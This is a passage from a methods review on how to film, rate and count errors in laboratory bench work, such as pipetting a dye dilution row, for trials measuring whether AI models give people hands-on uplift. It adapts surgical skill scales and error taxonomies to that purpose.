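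Film of sensitive techniques can also teach them to viewers. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey handling skills better than text. An archive of well-performed laboratory work could therefore provide some of the uplift that the trial set out to measure. Footage of a dye row is harmless, but for sensitive tasks organisers can have raters watch on controlled computers without downloading anything, and publish the scores without the film. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the Active Site results before authorising it, and a film archive needs at least as careful a review.

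### Behaviour on camera

People may work differently when they know someone will watch, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 studies in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*. Pooling the surveys, they estimated that 48% of participants noticed the camera, 19% had concerns about it and 15% said they had changed their behaviour. The last figure (95% confidence interval 8% to 23%) comes from self-reports in nine very different studies.

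Six of the 28 studies used objective measures, with mixed results. The one closest to bench work counted technical errors as people put on protective equipment and found no sign that the camera changed their behaviour. Colonoscopists did seem to react to being recorded. *Digital Recording and Documentation of Endoscopic Procedures* describes a small study in which Rex and colleagues recorded seven of them with and without their knowledge, and found that their examinations were more thorough when they knew they were being recorded.

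Taking part in research may change behaviour, with or without a camera. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, pooled 15 studies and found an odds ratio of 1.41, where 1 means no effect. In the six randomised or pilot randomised trials, the ratio was 1.08 and the confidence interval included 1. These studies measured outcomes such as sleep and prescribing, so they are weak evidence about pipetting. Herath and colleagues consider deliberate displays of skill to be at high risk of this effect, particularly when participants know what the researchers are measuring.

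Several precautions are easy to take. Organisers can run the cameras for some days before scoring begins, because six studies in Herath and colleagues' review reported that people grew more comfortable, or reacted less, the longer they were filmed. In *Development of a video-observation method for examining doctors’ clinical and interpersonal skills*, five of nine filmed doctors in Nigeria recommended less conspicuous cameras, and two found it distracting when someone switched the camera on and off between patients. Two also suggested asking for consent on a different day from the filming.

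Filming both arms the same way only partly protects the comparison. Suppose that without cameras, participants would change tips at 60% of the required points in the internet arm and 80% in the AI arm. If being filmed makes everyone more careful and raises these rates to 90% and 95%, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. Cameras could also affect the AI arm alone, if people hesitate to ask a chatbot a basic question while someone may be watching. Organisers could check for both effects by leaving a random part of each arm unfilmed and comparing the assay results of filmed and unfilmed participants, although this would detect only a large difference if few participants finish.

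## Rating scales borrowed from surgery

Raters need a form to turn film into scores. The best known in surgery is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), developed at the University of Toronto in the 1990s. At the time, senior surgeons usually judged trainees by watching them without set criteria. *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery* (Moorthy, Munz and colleagues, 2003) reports that even experienced surgeons disagree a good deal when they judge this way. Winckel, Reznick and colleagues had tried a far more detailed form in *Reliability and construct validity of a Structured Technical Skills Assessment Form* (1994). Its first part listed about 120 components of an operation, which the observer filled in while the surgeon was still working.

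In an OSATS examination, trainees perform a procedure at each of six or eight stations, on a bench model or a live animal, within a fixed time. Examiners score each performance with a checklist and a global rating scale. The checklist is specific to the procedure and lists actions to be marked done or not done. The global rating scale is the same for every procedure and covers broad skill dimensions, each scored on a scale with described levels. Its seven dimensions are each scored from 1 to 5, for a total of 7 to 35: respect for tissue, time and motion, instrument handling, knowledge of instruments, use of assistants, flow of operation and forward planning, and knowledge of the specific procedure.

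The form describes levels 1, 3 and 5, and raters use 2 and 4 for performances in between. For instrument handling, level 1 means repeated tentative or awkward moves, level 3 means competent use that occasionally looks stiff, and level 5 means fluid moves with no awkwardness. These descriptions, known as anchors, tie the score to a standard. Without them, a rater who has just watched three poor performances might give a mediocre fourth one full marks. Raters still have to use judgement, because one rater can describe three awkward moves as "repeated" and another can describe the same moves as "occasional".

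### General and specific tools

Keyhole surgeons watch a flat screen and use long instruments, which takes skills that OSATS does not list. *A global assessment tool for evaluation of intraoperative laparoscopic skills* (Vassiliou, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) introduced the Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS) to cover these skills. GOALS has five dimensions, again scored 1 to 5: depth perception, use of both hands together, efficiency, tissue handling and autonomy.

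The extra detail may not change the total much. Vergis and Steigerwald (2017), in *A Preliminary Investigation of General and Technique-specific Assessments*, had 14 first-year residents remove a pig's gallbladder and found a correlation of 0.96 between their OSATS and GOALS totals. The same surgeon filled in both forms for each resident, so a good or bad overall impression would have moved both totals together and inflated the correlation. Vergis and Steigerwald add that the more specific anchors in GOALS might still give a trainee more useful feedback.

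Other tools cover a single procedure. Surgeons have published 15 tools for rating technical skill in gallbladder removal, of which seven are generic, four are specific to that operation and four combine the two approaches. The ten-step scale that Ober and colleagues used for chest tubes is also specific to its procedure. A procedure-specific tool shows which step went badly, but the organisers of a trial with five tasks, like Active Site's, would have to write and test five checklists, whereas they could use a single global scale for every task.

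### Global ratings against checklists

The early evidence favoured global ratings. *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (Martin, Regehr and colleagues, 1997) tested 20 residents, and only the global ratings separated those at different stages of training. *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales* (Regehr, MacRae and colleagues, 1998) tested 53 residents with one to six years of training at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then a global scale, while another used only the global scale. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the first surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. Filling in the checklist first did not improve the global ratings.

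A checklist records whether an action happened and ignores how well the person did it. A technician and a careful novice might both change tips at every required point in the dye row and get identical marks, even though the technician's hands are steady and the novice fumbles every tip. Experts can even lose marks by being efficient. A technician who makes each tube straight from the stock skips several checklist items that a novice would complete.

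Checklists also tend to weight every item equally. With a balance under the rack, raters could mark each of the ten volumes in the dye row as right or wrong. The participant with one air bubble would then score 9 out of 10 and fail the assay, while the participant whose dial stood at 450 µL throughout would score 0 and pass. More worryingly, *Assessment of Technical Competence for Central Venous Catheterization* (Ma, 2014) found that high checklist scores did not rule out incompetence among trainees placing a tube in a large vein. High scores were associated with higher ratings of technical ability but lower ratings of safety.

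However, much of the case for global ratings is that scores rise with years of training. Researchers take this as evidence that the ratings measure skill, but confidence also rises with training. In an uplift trial, a scale that partly rewards confidence could produce a false difference in skill between the arms.

Some of the findings against checklists are also weak. In Vassiliou and colleagues' study of 21 people, GOALS separated novices from experienced surgeons and the checklist did not, but the checklist's p-value was 0.09, and a useful but noisier measure might give that result in so small a group. Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. In pooled results from simulation studies published by early 2013 that used both kinds of score, the correlation between them was 0.76, and raters agreed about equally well on either. Global ratings were still more consistent from one station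 to the next (0.80 against 0.69).

Regehr and colleagues stress that the results for global ratings also depend on expert raters. Someone who has never pipetted can see whether a participant changed the tip but has little basis for rating how fluid the work looked. Checklists are the better choice when organisers can't get enough experienced technicians or want to know which step went wrong. They may also work better for scoring novices, who differ a great deal in whether they know the steps.

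Organisers can use both a checklist and a global scale, though this takes extra time. Rashidi Maybodi, Keshmiri and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of suturing and scaling skills of periodontology and oral medicine residents*, had raters watch each film once without scoring, a second time for the checklist and a third time for the global scale.

### The seven dimensions at the bench

Most of the OSATS dimensions have a counterpart in the dye task, but not all of them belong in a trial.

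| OSATS dimension | Counterpart at the bench | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for tissue | Care of samples and reagents: no contamination, spills or mix-ups | Yes |
| Time and motion | Economy of movement: few wasted reaches or repeated actions | Yes |
| Instrument handling | Pipette handling: even plunger strokes, steady tip | Yes |
| Knowledge of instruments | Choosing and setting equipment: the right pipette for the volume, the right dial reading | Yes, if participants have a choice to make |
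| Use of assistants | Use of an AI model or other help | No |
| Flow of operation and forward planning | Flow of work: materials set out, no losing track of the tubes | Yes, with a rule about pauses |
| Knowledge of the specific procedure | Knowing what comes next and why | No, use other records |

"Use of assistants" is the most dangerous item to carry over because it could make the treatment part of the outcome. The OSATS description of level 1 includes failing to use assistants. If raters treated a chatbot as an assistant, everyone in the internet arm would get 1 point, while people in the AI arm could get up to 5. If the AI arm averaged 4, the arms' total scores would differ by 3 points even if their manual performance were identical.

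Surgical researchers can avoid the problem by giving everyone the same help. Chartrand, Soucisse and colleagues (2021), in *Self-directed learning by video as a means to improve technical skills*, used one assistant throughout, who did only what the residents asked. Organisers of an uplift trial can't give both arms the same AI help, because that help is what they are testing. They could redefine the dimension as the use of laboratory staff, if both arms have the same staff under the same rules, but a simple count of requests for help would be clearer. How well people use a chatbot is still worth measuring, and organisers can score it separately in the AI arm as long as they leave that score out of the comparison between arms.

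Two other dimensions have the same problem, though less obviously. A surgeon who often stops, or needs to discuss the next move, gets 1 for flow, and one who needs instruction at most steps gets 1 for knowledge of the procedure. A participant who reads every step off a screen might therefore score badly on both while doing excellent work. If an editor has removed the consultations to hide which arm the participant was in, the same participant might score 5. For flow, raters could ignore time spent reading in either arm and judge only the work in between. Knowledge of the procedure is best left out, because film can't show whether a participant understood a step or copied it. Autonomy in GOALS has the same flaw, since its top level requires working without prompting.

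Five dimensions remain, for a total of 5 to 25. Draft anchors for three of them might look like this:

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care of samples and reagents | Puts a used tip into the wrong liquid at most transfers, or spills repeatedly | Keeps the liquids apart, with one or two lapses in the row, such as a reused tip or a lost drop | Never puts a used tip into the wrong liquid, loses no visible liquid, and closes the stock bottle after use |
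| Pipette handling | Jerks the plunger or draws in air at most transfers, and often needs several tries | Usually presses and releases evenly, with one or two hesitant or repeated draws | Presses and releases slowly and evenly every time, with the tip at a steady depth |
| Flow of work | Stops repeatedly to fetch missing items or work out which tube is next | Sets out most items before starting, and loses track once or twice | Sets out everything before starting, and works down the row without losing track |

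Phrases such as "one or two lapses in the row" are more specific than the "occasionally" used in surgical scales, so they leave raters less room to differ. But making the wording too specific would turn the global scale back into a checklist. Ratings of pipette handling in particular need some terms that only an experienced rater can apply. Organisers would also have to test the anchors on video of both technicians and novices before using them in a trial.

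### Rubrics from teaching laboratories

Chemistry teachers already rate some of these skills. *A Laboratory Module for Physical Chemistry and Analytical Chemistry* (Delattre, Labeille and colleagues, 2025) reports instructors' ratings of 26 students in two year groups. The ratings split the use of micropipettes, the kind needed for the dye row, into five parts: avoiding contamination, pipette angle, storage, changing tips, and prewetting, which means rinsing the tip with the liquid before measuring. A single mark for pipetting would have hidden the contrast in the second group, where the average for prewetting was 2.56 out of 5 but all 12 students got 5 for changing tips.

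However, the anchors would not suit an uplift trial, because they describe how much experience the student has, from none at level 1 to extensive at level 5, rather than what the student physically does. Read literally, they would require a score of 1 for every participant in a trial of novices, however well the person worked.

In *Improving and Assessing Student Hands-On Laboratory Skills through Digital Badging*, Hensiek, DeKorver and colleagues (2016) had students film themselves using a burette, a glass tube with a tap for measuring out liquid. Teaching assistants checked each video against a list of steps and approved or denied it. Of the 681 students who completed the whole exercise in one course, 107 had their first video denied and a later one approved. Marking a class of 24 videos took 45 to 75 minutes, or two to three minutes each, which suggests that a short checklist is practical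 even for a large trial. But Hensiek and colleagues report reliability only for the student surveys, not for the decisions to approve or deny. Students also chose which attempt to submit, so the videos may show their best work rather than their usual work.

Tenney, Russell and Casey (2024), in *Critiquing lab technique videos prior to class*, divided the use of a 10 mL glass pipette into ten steps. Students used the list to criticise other people's films, but the researchers judged the students' own technique by weighing the water they delivered. The target was 9.98 grams. The 451 students who had done this exercise averaged 9.95 grams, and an earlier class of 434 who had only watched a model film averaged 9.92 grams, a difference that was not statistically significant. More students were consistent than accurate, which may mean that many repeated the same mistake each time, as the participant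 with the dial at 450 µL does. The researchers couldn't tell from the weights which of the ten steps was at fault.

Some courses use formal examinations or rubrics. *Developing laboratory skills by incorporating peer-review and digital badges* describes structured chemistry examinations, modelled on clinical ones, in which examiners score students on a sheet as they do tasks such as weighing. A university project, *Does the General Chemistry Lab curriculum build the students' lab techniques?*, uses an eight-point rubric to score filmed technique. These tools could supply items for a bench scale, but their use in teaching does not show that they can detect a difference between the arms of a trial.

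### What validation requires

Researchers validate a score for a particular use, so a scale that works for surgical trainees has to be validated again for laboratory work. According to *What counts as validity evidence?* (2013), a review of simulation-based assessments, the current standard calls for five kinds of evidence. These concern the content of the form, the raters' response process, the internal structure of the scores, how the scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of using them.

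Content evidence concerns whether the form covers the right things. Rashidi Maybodi and colleagues convened a panel of four dental specialists, who could borrow an existing checklist and rating scale for stitching but had to write new ones for removing hardened deposits from teeth. Anyone adapting OSATS to pipetting would have to do similar work. For the dye row, experienced technicians would check that the anchors include the faults that matter and that no anchor raises or lowers a score because someone used AI.

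Response process refers to whether raters use the form as its designers intended. In Ma's research, the handling of the sterile drape was not fully visible in 94% of the videos, and the missing view seemed to matter to the rating in about half. Raters who can't see a step may score it from their general impression of the person. Organisers can check for this by asking a few raters to explain their scores aloud as they watch.

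Internal structure covers agreement between raters and how the parts of the score fit together. Ma found that the global scale measured two things, technical ability and safety. If a bench scale divides in the same way, a quick, fluent participant who contaminates the stock bottle could get the same total as a slow one who works cleanly, so the organisers would do better to report two scores.

Scores should relate to other variables in expected ways. Technicians should outscore novices, a participant's scores should rise with practice, and scores should correlate somewhat with the plate reader's results. Regehr and colleagues found that global ratings predicted independent judgements of the finished work better than checklists did. The correlation with the assay should not be perfect, however, because the video would then add no information.

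Evidence about consequences is the hardest to collect because it concerns how people act on the score. A surgical trainee with a low score may get extra practice, and researchers can check whether it helped. An uplift trial's score may influence whether a company restricts a model, and nobody can easily observe what would have happened otherwise.

### Feedback, examinations and trials

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015) explains Kane's framework, which treats validation as a chain of inferences from one observation to a final decision. For OSATS, there are four inferences: that the rating records the performance fairly (scoring), that other stations and raters would give a similar result (generalisation), that performance in the test reflects performance in real work (extrapolation), and that the resulting action is justified (decision).

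By February 2013, researchers had published 29 studies of OSATS, all about surgical skills. They support using it to give trainees feedback. Support for using it in high-stakes examinations is weaker, because there was little evidence on generalisation beyond agreement between raters, and none linked scores from a full set of stations to performance in real clinical settings. For evaluating teaching programmes, the evidence on generalisation and extrapolation was reasonable. No study had tested decisions based on the scores. De Montbrun, Louridas and Grantcharov (2017) later followed 133 residents and concluded, in *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency*, that passing OSATS in the first year can predict later performance.

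Using ratings as a trial endpoint is most like using them in programme evaluation. Organisers compare the averages of two groups, and no participant passes or fails because of a rating. Random errors in individual scores largely cancel out within an arm, although the trial needs more participants to compensate for them. But the conclusion may influence decisions as serious as those based on any examination, and averaging does not remove a bias that affects only one arm.

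Generalisation is a particular problem for a trial that films only one task. In Regehr and colleagues' study, the global ratings had a reliability of 0.85 over eight stations. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard one for shortening a test, gives a reliability of about 0.85/(8 − 7 × 0.85), or 0.41, for a single station. More than half of the variation in scores at one station would therefore come from something other than lasting differences in general skill. The residents in that study also ranged from one to six years of training. Novices are probably more alike, which would lower the reliability further.

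Extrapolating from a test task to other work is also uncertain. Martin and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 between scores on bench models and on live animals after correcting for measurement error, so the two formats shared about half of their variation even though both tested surgery. A dye row probably differs more from the other laboratory work it stands in for than a bench model does from a live animal.

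Chartrand and colleagues used OSATS as the primary endpoint of a trial. They filmed 22 residents joining two pieces of pig bowel, gave half of them an expert's instructional video, and filmed everyone again about three weeks later. Two surgeons scored the silent films, which showed only gloved hands, without knowing which group each resident was in. The average total score rose from 23.9 to 29.6 in the video group and from 23.6 to 27.1 in the control group, and the final difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With 11 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more. Chartrand and colleagues estimate that 18 per group would have been enough to detect the difference they saw. But the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so their figure of 4.6 points implies about 35 per group.

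The groups did not differ significantly on any of the seven dimensions, although the video group improved significantly on all seven and the control group on only four. Those counts therefore do not show that the video taught the other three skills. Organisers can avoid this misreading by naming one total score as the endpoint before the trial and comparing the arms directly.

*An Examination of the Impact of Simulation and Multimedia Instruction* (Lord, 2017) also found no difference between two groups of residents who had learned to place a tube in a large vein in different ways, although the global scales outperformed the checklists and the tools for counting critical errors. A scale can rank individuals well and still show no gap between groups, either because the teaching method made no difference or because the study was too small.

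### When everyone is a novice

If every participant is a beginner, scores may cluster at the bottom of the scale (a floor effect). In *Validation and reliability of Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills* (Malik, Naeem and colleagues, 2016), two blinded raters scored films of surgeons in Lahore. Residents in their first three years averaged 7.64 on the GOALS scale of 5 to 25, with a standard deviation of about 1, so most of their ratings on individual items must have been 1 or 2.

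Novices sometimes score higher. Vassiliou and colleagues' residents, also in their first three years, averaged 13 on the same scale. Vergis and Steigerwald tested first-year residents after some instruction, and the residents' scores ranged from 7 to 19 on GOALS and from 9 to 26 on OSATS. The residents may have differed in ability, or the raters may have read the anchors differently. Either way, organisers can't predict their own participants' scores from published averages. Surgical residents are also doctors with some practice using their hands, whereas participants in an uplift trial may never have held a pipette.

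A floor effect hides real differences. Suppose people in the internet arm reuse a pipette tip at nine of the ten transfers that call for a fresh one, and people in the AI arm do so at six. The AI arm makes a third fewer mistakes, but both arms reuse tips "at most transfers", so both get 1 for care of samples. The ratings would show no uplift, even in a larger trial.

Organisers can test for this by filming a few novices beforehand and checking the spread of their scores. If most are at the bottom, writing descriptions for levels 2 and 4 can help, as can making level 1 cover only the worst work that novices produce. Changing the scale rules out comparison with published surgical scores, but that comparison means little for pipetting. Scoring later attempts as well as the first may also help, because participants have had time to improve. Scores in the same group can also bunch at the top on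 some dimensions, as they did when all 12 of Delattre and colleagues' students got full marks for changing tips, so each dimension needs its own check.

*The Challenge of Teaching Essential Immunology Laboratory Skills to Undergraduates* reports that teachers considered grading pipetting but decided against it, because some students had never held a pipette before and grading their dexterity seemed unjust. That objection has less force in a trial, because random assignment spreads earlier experience across the arms and nobody's grade depends on the result.

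## Naming and counting errors

A low rating for care of samples doesn't show whether the participant reused tips, spilled dye or drew from the wrong tube. To find out, organisers need an error taxonomy, a fixed set of categories with rules for naming and counting errors. Surgical researchers have built several. The most detailed is Observational Clinical Human Reliability Analysis (OCHRA), which raters apply to unedited video of an operation.

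### How OCHRA works

OCHRA was developed from human reliability analysis, which engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the military use to study how human error affects a system's safety. Tang and Cuschieri (2020) explain in *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis* that the industrial methods are predictive, because analysts want to know what could go wrong before an aircraft takes off. Surgeons can instead film an operation and record what did go wrong. In the first such study, from 1998, researchers found 189 errors in 20 gallbladder removals.

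The error categories come from an industrial method called SHERPA (the systematic human error reduction and prediction approach). In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, five surgeons used SHERPA as it was originally designed, to predict errors. They divided a hand operation into subtasks, listed the credible errors in each, and estimated how likely each error was. Technicians could analyse the nine steps of the dye task in the same way before a trial, which would also show the organisers what the cameras need to capture.

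An OCHRA analysis starts with a similar breakdown of the task into steps, including the acceptable variations in technique. The rater then watches the video and stops at every departure from this list. Muthukumarasamy, Zino and colleagues (2022), in *Development of Surgical Error Reduction System (SERS) for Laparoscopic Appendectomy*, define an error as something that the person did not intend, that a set of rules did not allow or an outside observer did not want, or that took the task outside acceptable limits. The rater assigns each error to one of ten modes.

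| OCHRA error mode | Example from the dye row |
|---|---|
| 1. Step not done | The participant leaves a tube unlabelled, skips a tube or doesn't mix it |
| 2. Step partly done | The participant mixes three times instead of five |
| 3. Step repeated | The participant adds water to the same tube twice |
| 4. Second step done in addition | The participant mixes a tube, then also tops it up with water |
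| 5. Second step done instead of the first | The participant shakes a tube instead of mixing with the pipette |
| 6. Step out of order | The participant loads the plate before mixing tube 5 |
| 7. Too much | The participant sets the dial to 550 µL |
| 8. Too little | An air bubble cuts a transfer to 450 µL |
| 9. Wrong orientation, direction or place | The participant releases dye onto the rim of a tube |
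| 10. Wrong object | The participant takes the liquid for tube 3 from tube 1 |

Finally, the rater records the consequence of each error. A consequential error does harm or takes time to correct, while an inconsequential one only makes harm more likely. Some teams also record how the surgeon recovered.

Modes 1 to 6 are procedural: the person did the wrong steps or did them in the wrong order. Modes 7 to 10 concern how the person carried out a step. OCHRA researchers call these "execution" modes, but "handling" is clearer, since skipping a step is also an execution error in the ordinary sense. Muthukumarasamy and colleagues argue that surgeons can reduce procedural errors by learning the procedure better, and can reduce handling errors through practice and better instruments. If that also holds in the laboratory, written advice from a chatbot should prevent more procedural errors than handling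 errors, and an uplift trial could test this by counting the two separately. But the modes describe only what an observer can see, so they can't distinguish errors caused by bad advice from slips.

The split between handling and procedural errors also depends heavily on the raters' rules. Schwab, Curtis and colleagues (2019), in *3D laparoscopy does not reduce operative duration or errors*, found that 75% of the errors in gallbladder removals were handling errors. *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) examined the same operation and found that about 96% of errors were procedural, mostly repeated or unnecessary steps. Schwab and colleagues counted only errors that had consequences, and repeating a step often has none.

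### The Generic Error Rating Tool

Breaking down every new task into steps is slow. *Error rating tool to identify and analyse technical errors and events* (Bonrath, Zevin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Generic Error Rating Tool (GERT), which avoids this by using the same nine surgical tasks, such as clipping and suturing, for every keyhole operation. GERT has only four error categories: too much force or distance, too little of either, a poor view, and an instrument pointing the wrong way.

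GERT also separates errors from events. An error is "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal", and an event is something that may need extra measures to prevent harm. In *Error-based assessment of technical performance in pediatric laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair*, for example, a slipping grasper was an error and bleeding was an event. In the dye row, the air bubble would be the error and the weak tubes would be the event. This distinction prevents raters from counting one mistake twice.

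GERT has no category for omitted steps or steps done in the wrong order, and beginners often make both mistakes. Tang and Cuschieri describe a laboratory study of 60 surgical trainees in which these two mistakes and excessive force accounted for 92% of consequential errors. OCHRA's modes therefore suit beginners better, although organisers can still use GERT's distinction between errors and events.

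Little evidence links OCHRA or GERT error counts to patient outcomes. Grüter and colleagues found one relevant study of each tool. OCHRA error counts correlated with blood loss (0.61), while GERT counts did not differ significantly between patients with and without complications.

### 2,507 errors in 266 minutes

In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, Sirajudeen, Boal and colleagues (2024) used 54 films of eight surgeons stitching a group of veins during robotic removal of the prostate. Other researchers had already divided the films into gestures, such as pushing the needle through tissue. Raters went through the films frame by frame and marked where each error, including the recovery from it, began and ended.

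The films lasted 266 minutes and contained 2,507 errors, or 9.4 a minute. The largest categories were poor instrument control (686) and multiple attempts (510). The needle was out of view in another 259 errors, 249 of which occurred while the surgeon was tying a knot.

One rater spent an estimated 100 hours on the 266 minutes of film, including the skill ratings, or about 23 hours per hour of film. At that pace, a ten-minute film of a dye row would take nearly four hours to rate.

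Coarser coding is much faster. Boal, Reali and colleagues (2025), in *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery*, took 181 hours to code 110.5 hours of film, about 1.6 hours per hour of film. They also reported results that excluded instrument clashes and needles out of view, which were numerous but unlikely to matter.

| Study | Minutes of film | Errors | Errors per minute |
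|---|---|---|---|
| Sirajudeen and colleagues | 266 | 2,507 | 9.4 |
| Boal and colleagues, all errors | 6,635 | 1,540 | 0.23 |
| Boal and colleagues, without clashes and hidden needles | 6,635 | 538 | 0.08 |
| Schwab and colleagues, consequential errors only | 2,156 | 92 | 0.04 |

The highest rate is about 220 times the lowest. The operations and surgeons differed, but much of the gap must come from differences in what the raters counted as an error. Sirajudeen and colleagues set a low threshold because they wanted detailed data for training AI models. An error rate therefore means little without the counting rules, and organisers can't compare their participants with those in another trial unless both trials used the same rules.

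The study tested rater agreement on errors as well as on the skill scales, but only on the total for each film. In a subset of the films, two raters' totals correlated strongly (0.87) and differed by an average of 5.9 errors, slightly more than the 5 the team had set as acceptable. But two raters who each mark 46 errors in a film could have marked different ones, and the paper gives no figure for agreement on the type or timing of errors. Most films had only one rater. *The application of objective clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA)*, a study of basic robotic skills, reports a correlation of 0.93 between raters' error scores but also gives no figure for agreement on type or timing.

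Boal and colleagues checked whether raters had marked the same errors. For each film, they took all the errors that either of two raters had marked and calculated the share on which both agreed. The median across 11 films was 35%, rising to 90% after sessions in which the raters aligned their thresholds. Both figures come from the same films, so the 90% doesn't show how well the raters would agree on new ones. They often disagreed because one rater had missed an error, which is understandable when a film takes nearly six hours to code.

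### Error counts from laboratories and protective clothing

Researchers have rarely named and counted errors at the laboratory bench. Kim, Wyneken and colleagues (2024), in *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations*, describe their work as the first large-scale study of human reliability in life-science laboratories. In one part of the study, volunteers repeatedly pipetted a fluorescent liquid into plates, and the team inspected the work area for spills after each plate. The median volunteer with significant laboratory experience made about 4 errors per 1,000 manipulations, and the median volunteer with little experience made about 8. Volunteers noticed at most 52% of their own errors.

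The dye row has 15 liquid transfers: five of water, five of dye and five into the plate. If each counts as one manipulation, an inexperienced person who makes 8 errors per 1,000 would spill something in about one row in nine, so spills alone would be too rare to compare the arms of a small trial. The fluorescent liquid also can't reveal a wrong volume or a missing label.

Other counts come from the finished product. In *Teaching during COVID-19 pandemic in practical laboratory classes*, teachers found 5 errors in students' 81 attempts to load a sample into a gel. Three students had loaded too little or nothing, and two had contaminated the sample. The teachers identified these errors by looking at the gel, so they could count only mistakes that showed up in it.

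For novices, studies of home test kits may be a closer comparison. In *Usability vulnerabilities of elderly adults in at-home COVID-19 self-test kits*, researchers recorded errors for each task, and more people (25) made errors dispensing the liquid than on any other task. The review *Reliability of HIV rapid diagnostic tests for self-testing* includes a filmed study with a user error rate of 14.6%.

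The removal of protective clothing offers better examples of filmed error coding, because health workers have to follow a fixed sequence and a small slip can contaminate them. Suen, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-contamination during doffing of personal protective equipment by healthcare workers*, filmed 59 people putting on and taking off three outfits. The average deviation rate per removal step was 3.0%, 9.5% and 3.5%. The second outfit's rate was high largely because of one step, taking off the coverall and outer gloves together, which went wrong 58% of the time. The other 15 steps averaged 6.2%. An overall rate would not have shown this, so organisers should report errors by step as well. They should not tell participants about each deviation immediately, as this study did, because in an uplift trial that would amount to human tutoring in both arms.

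For *Common Behaviors and Faults When Doffing Personal Protective Equipment* (2019), Mumma, Durso and colleagues filmed 41 simulations at four hospitals with at least three cameras each. They identified 256 ways a step had failed across the eight removal steps the hospitals shared. Most of the failures were small, specific actions, such as not disinfecting the thumb, which is about the level of detail the dye row needs.

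### Counting rules for the bench

The ten modes overlap, so raters who see the same error may give it different names. A reused tip could be mode 1, because the participant skipped step 4, or mode 10, because a used tip is the wrong object. Three mixing strokes could be "partly done" or "too little". Organisers can settle such cases in advance. For example, they could label a missing step "not done" even if the participant did something else instead, unless the replacement is another way of achieving the same thing. They could label a shortfall "partly done" if it is in something raters count, such as strokes, and "too little" if it is in something raters measure, such as volume. These rules require everyone to work from the same reference protocol.

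Raters also need to know when an error begins and ends. A wrong action begins when it takes effect, such as when the tip enters the wrong tube. If the participant reaches towards the wrong tube but turns back before the tip touches the liquid, there is no error. An omission has no visible beginning, so raters can time it from the start of the next step. For example, if the participant doesn't change a used tip, the error begins when that tip draws up liquid. An error ends when the participant has corrected it or moved on.

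Raters count repeated errors separately if each occurred at a separate opportunity. A participant who reuses a tip at three transfers has made three errors, and the organisers can later divide that count by the number of opportunities. Several failed tries at one action, such as attaching a tip, count as one error at most. If a participant skips a whole tube, raters record one omission instead of separate ones for the tip, the transfer and the mixing.

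*Analysis of errors in laparoscopic surgical procedures* describes a simpler approach, in which raters looked for eight agreed errors in each minute of film. Raters don't have to decide exactly when an error begins or ends, but two reused pipette tips in the same minute would count as one error.

When one error causes others, raters should count only the first and note what it affected. A participant whose pipette is wrongly set to 450 µL for all ten transfers has made one setting error that affects ten volumes. A new slip or wrong decision counts as a separate error, even if an earlier mistake made it more likely.

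Errors still count if the participant corrects them. Each error also gets a recovery code: corrected at once, corrected later, correction attempted without success, or not corrected. In Boal and colleagues' study, surgeons took corrective action within the same subtask after 55% of the errors. Recovery is especially interesting in an uplift trial because a chatbot might help people correct errors without preventing any. The total number of errors would be the same in both arms, but fewer would remain uncorrected in the AI arm.

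The last code, severity, describes what the error would probably do to the row if left uncorrected. A level 1 error would be unlikely to change any result. A level 2 error could push a tube outside the 5% tolerance, and a level 3 error almost certainly would. Keeping severity separate from recovery lets a rater record a mistake as serious even if the participant caught it in time.

### One clip, line by line

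Suppose a clip begins after the participant has put 500 µL of water into each tube. The rater has the video and a log of the readings from a balance under the rack. The weight drops when the pipette draws liquid from one tube and rises when the liquid is released into another.

| Time | What the film and the balance show | Error mode | Severity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Fits a fresh tip and transfers 0.50 g of dye from the stock to tube 1 | None | – | – |
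| 0:14 | Mixes tube 1 three times | Partly done (step 6) | 2 | Not corrected |
| 0:22 | Keeps the same tip and transfers 0.50 g from tube 1 to tube 2 | Not done (step 4) | 1 | Not corrected |
| 0:34 | Mixes tube 2 five times | None | – | – |
| 0:43 | Gets a fresh tip to stay on at the third try | None | – | – |
| 0:55 | Draws liquid from tube 1 for tube 3, stops, returns it to tube 1 and changes the tip | Wrong object (step 7) | 3 | Corrected at once |
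| 1:12 | Draws up a visible air bubble and transfers 0.44 g from tube 2 to tube 3 | Too little (step 5) | 3 | Not corrected |
| 1:22 | Mixes tube 3 five times | None | – | – |
| 1:31 | Fits a fresh tip and transfers 0.50 g from tube 3 to tube 4 | None | – | – |
| 1:40 | Leans over the rack and hides tube 4 | Cannot see (step 6) | – | – |

The clip contains four errors, one of which the participant corrected. Reusing the tip at 0:22 is only a level 1 error because the tip had just been in tube 1 and went straight back into the same liquid. Reusing a tip while loading the plate could carry stronger dye into a weaker sample, which might justify level 2. A rater therefore has to understand the task as well as recognise the action.

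The fumbled tip at 0:43 is not an error under these rules, because it put nothing at risk. Sirajudeen and colleagues' raters might have counted it under "multiple attempts", their second-largest category.

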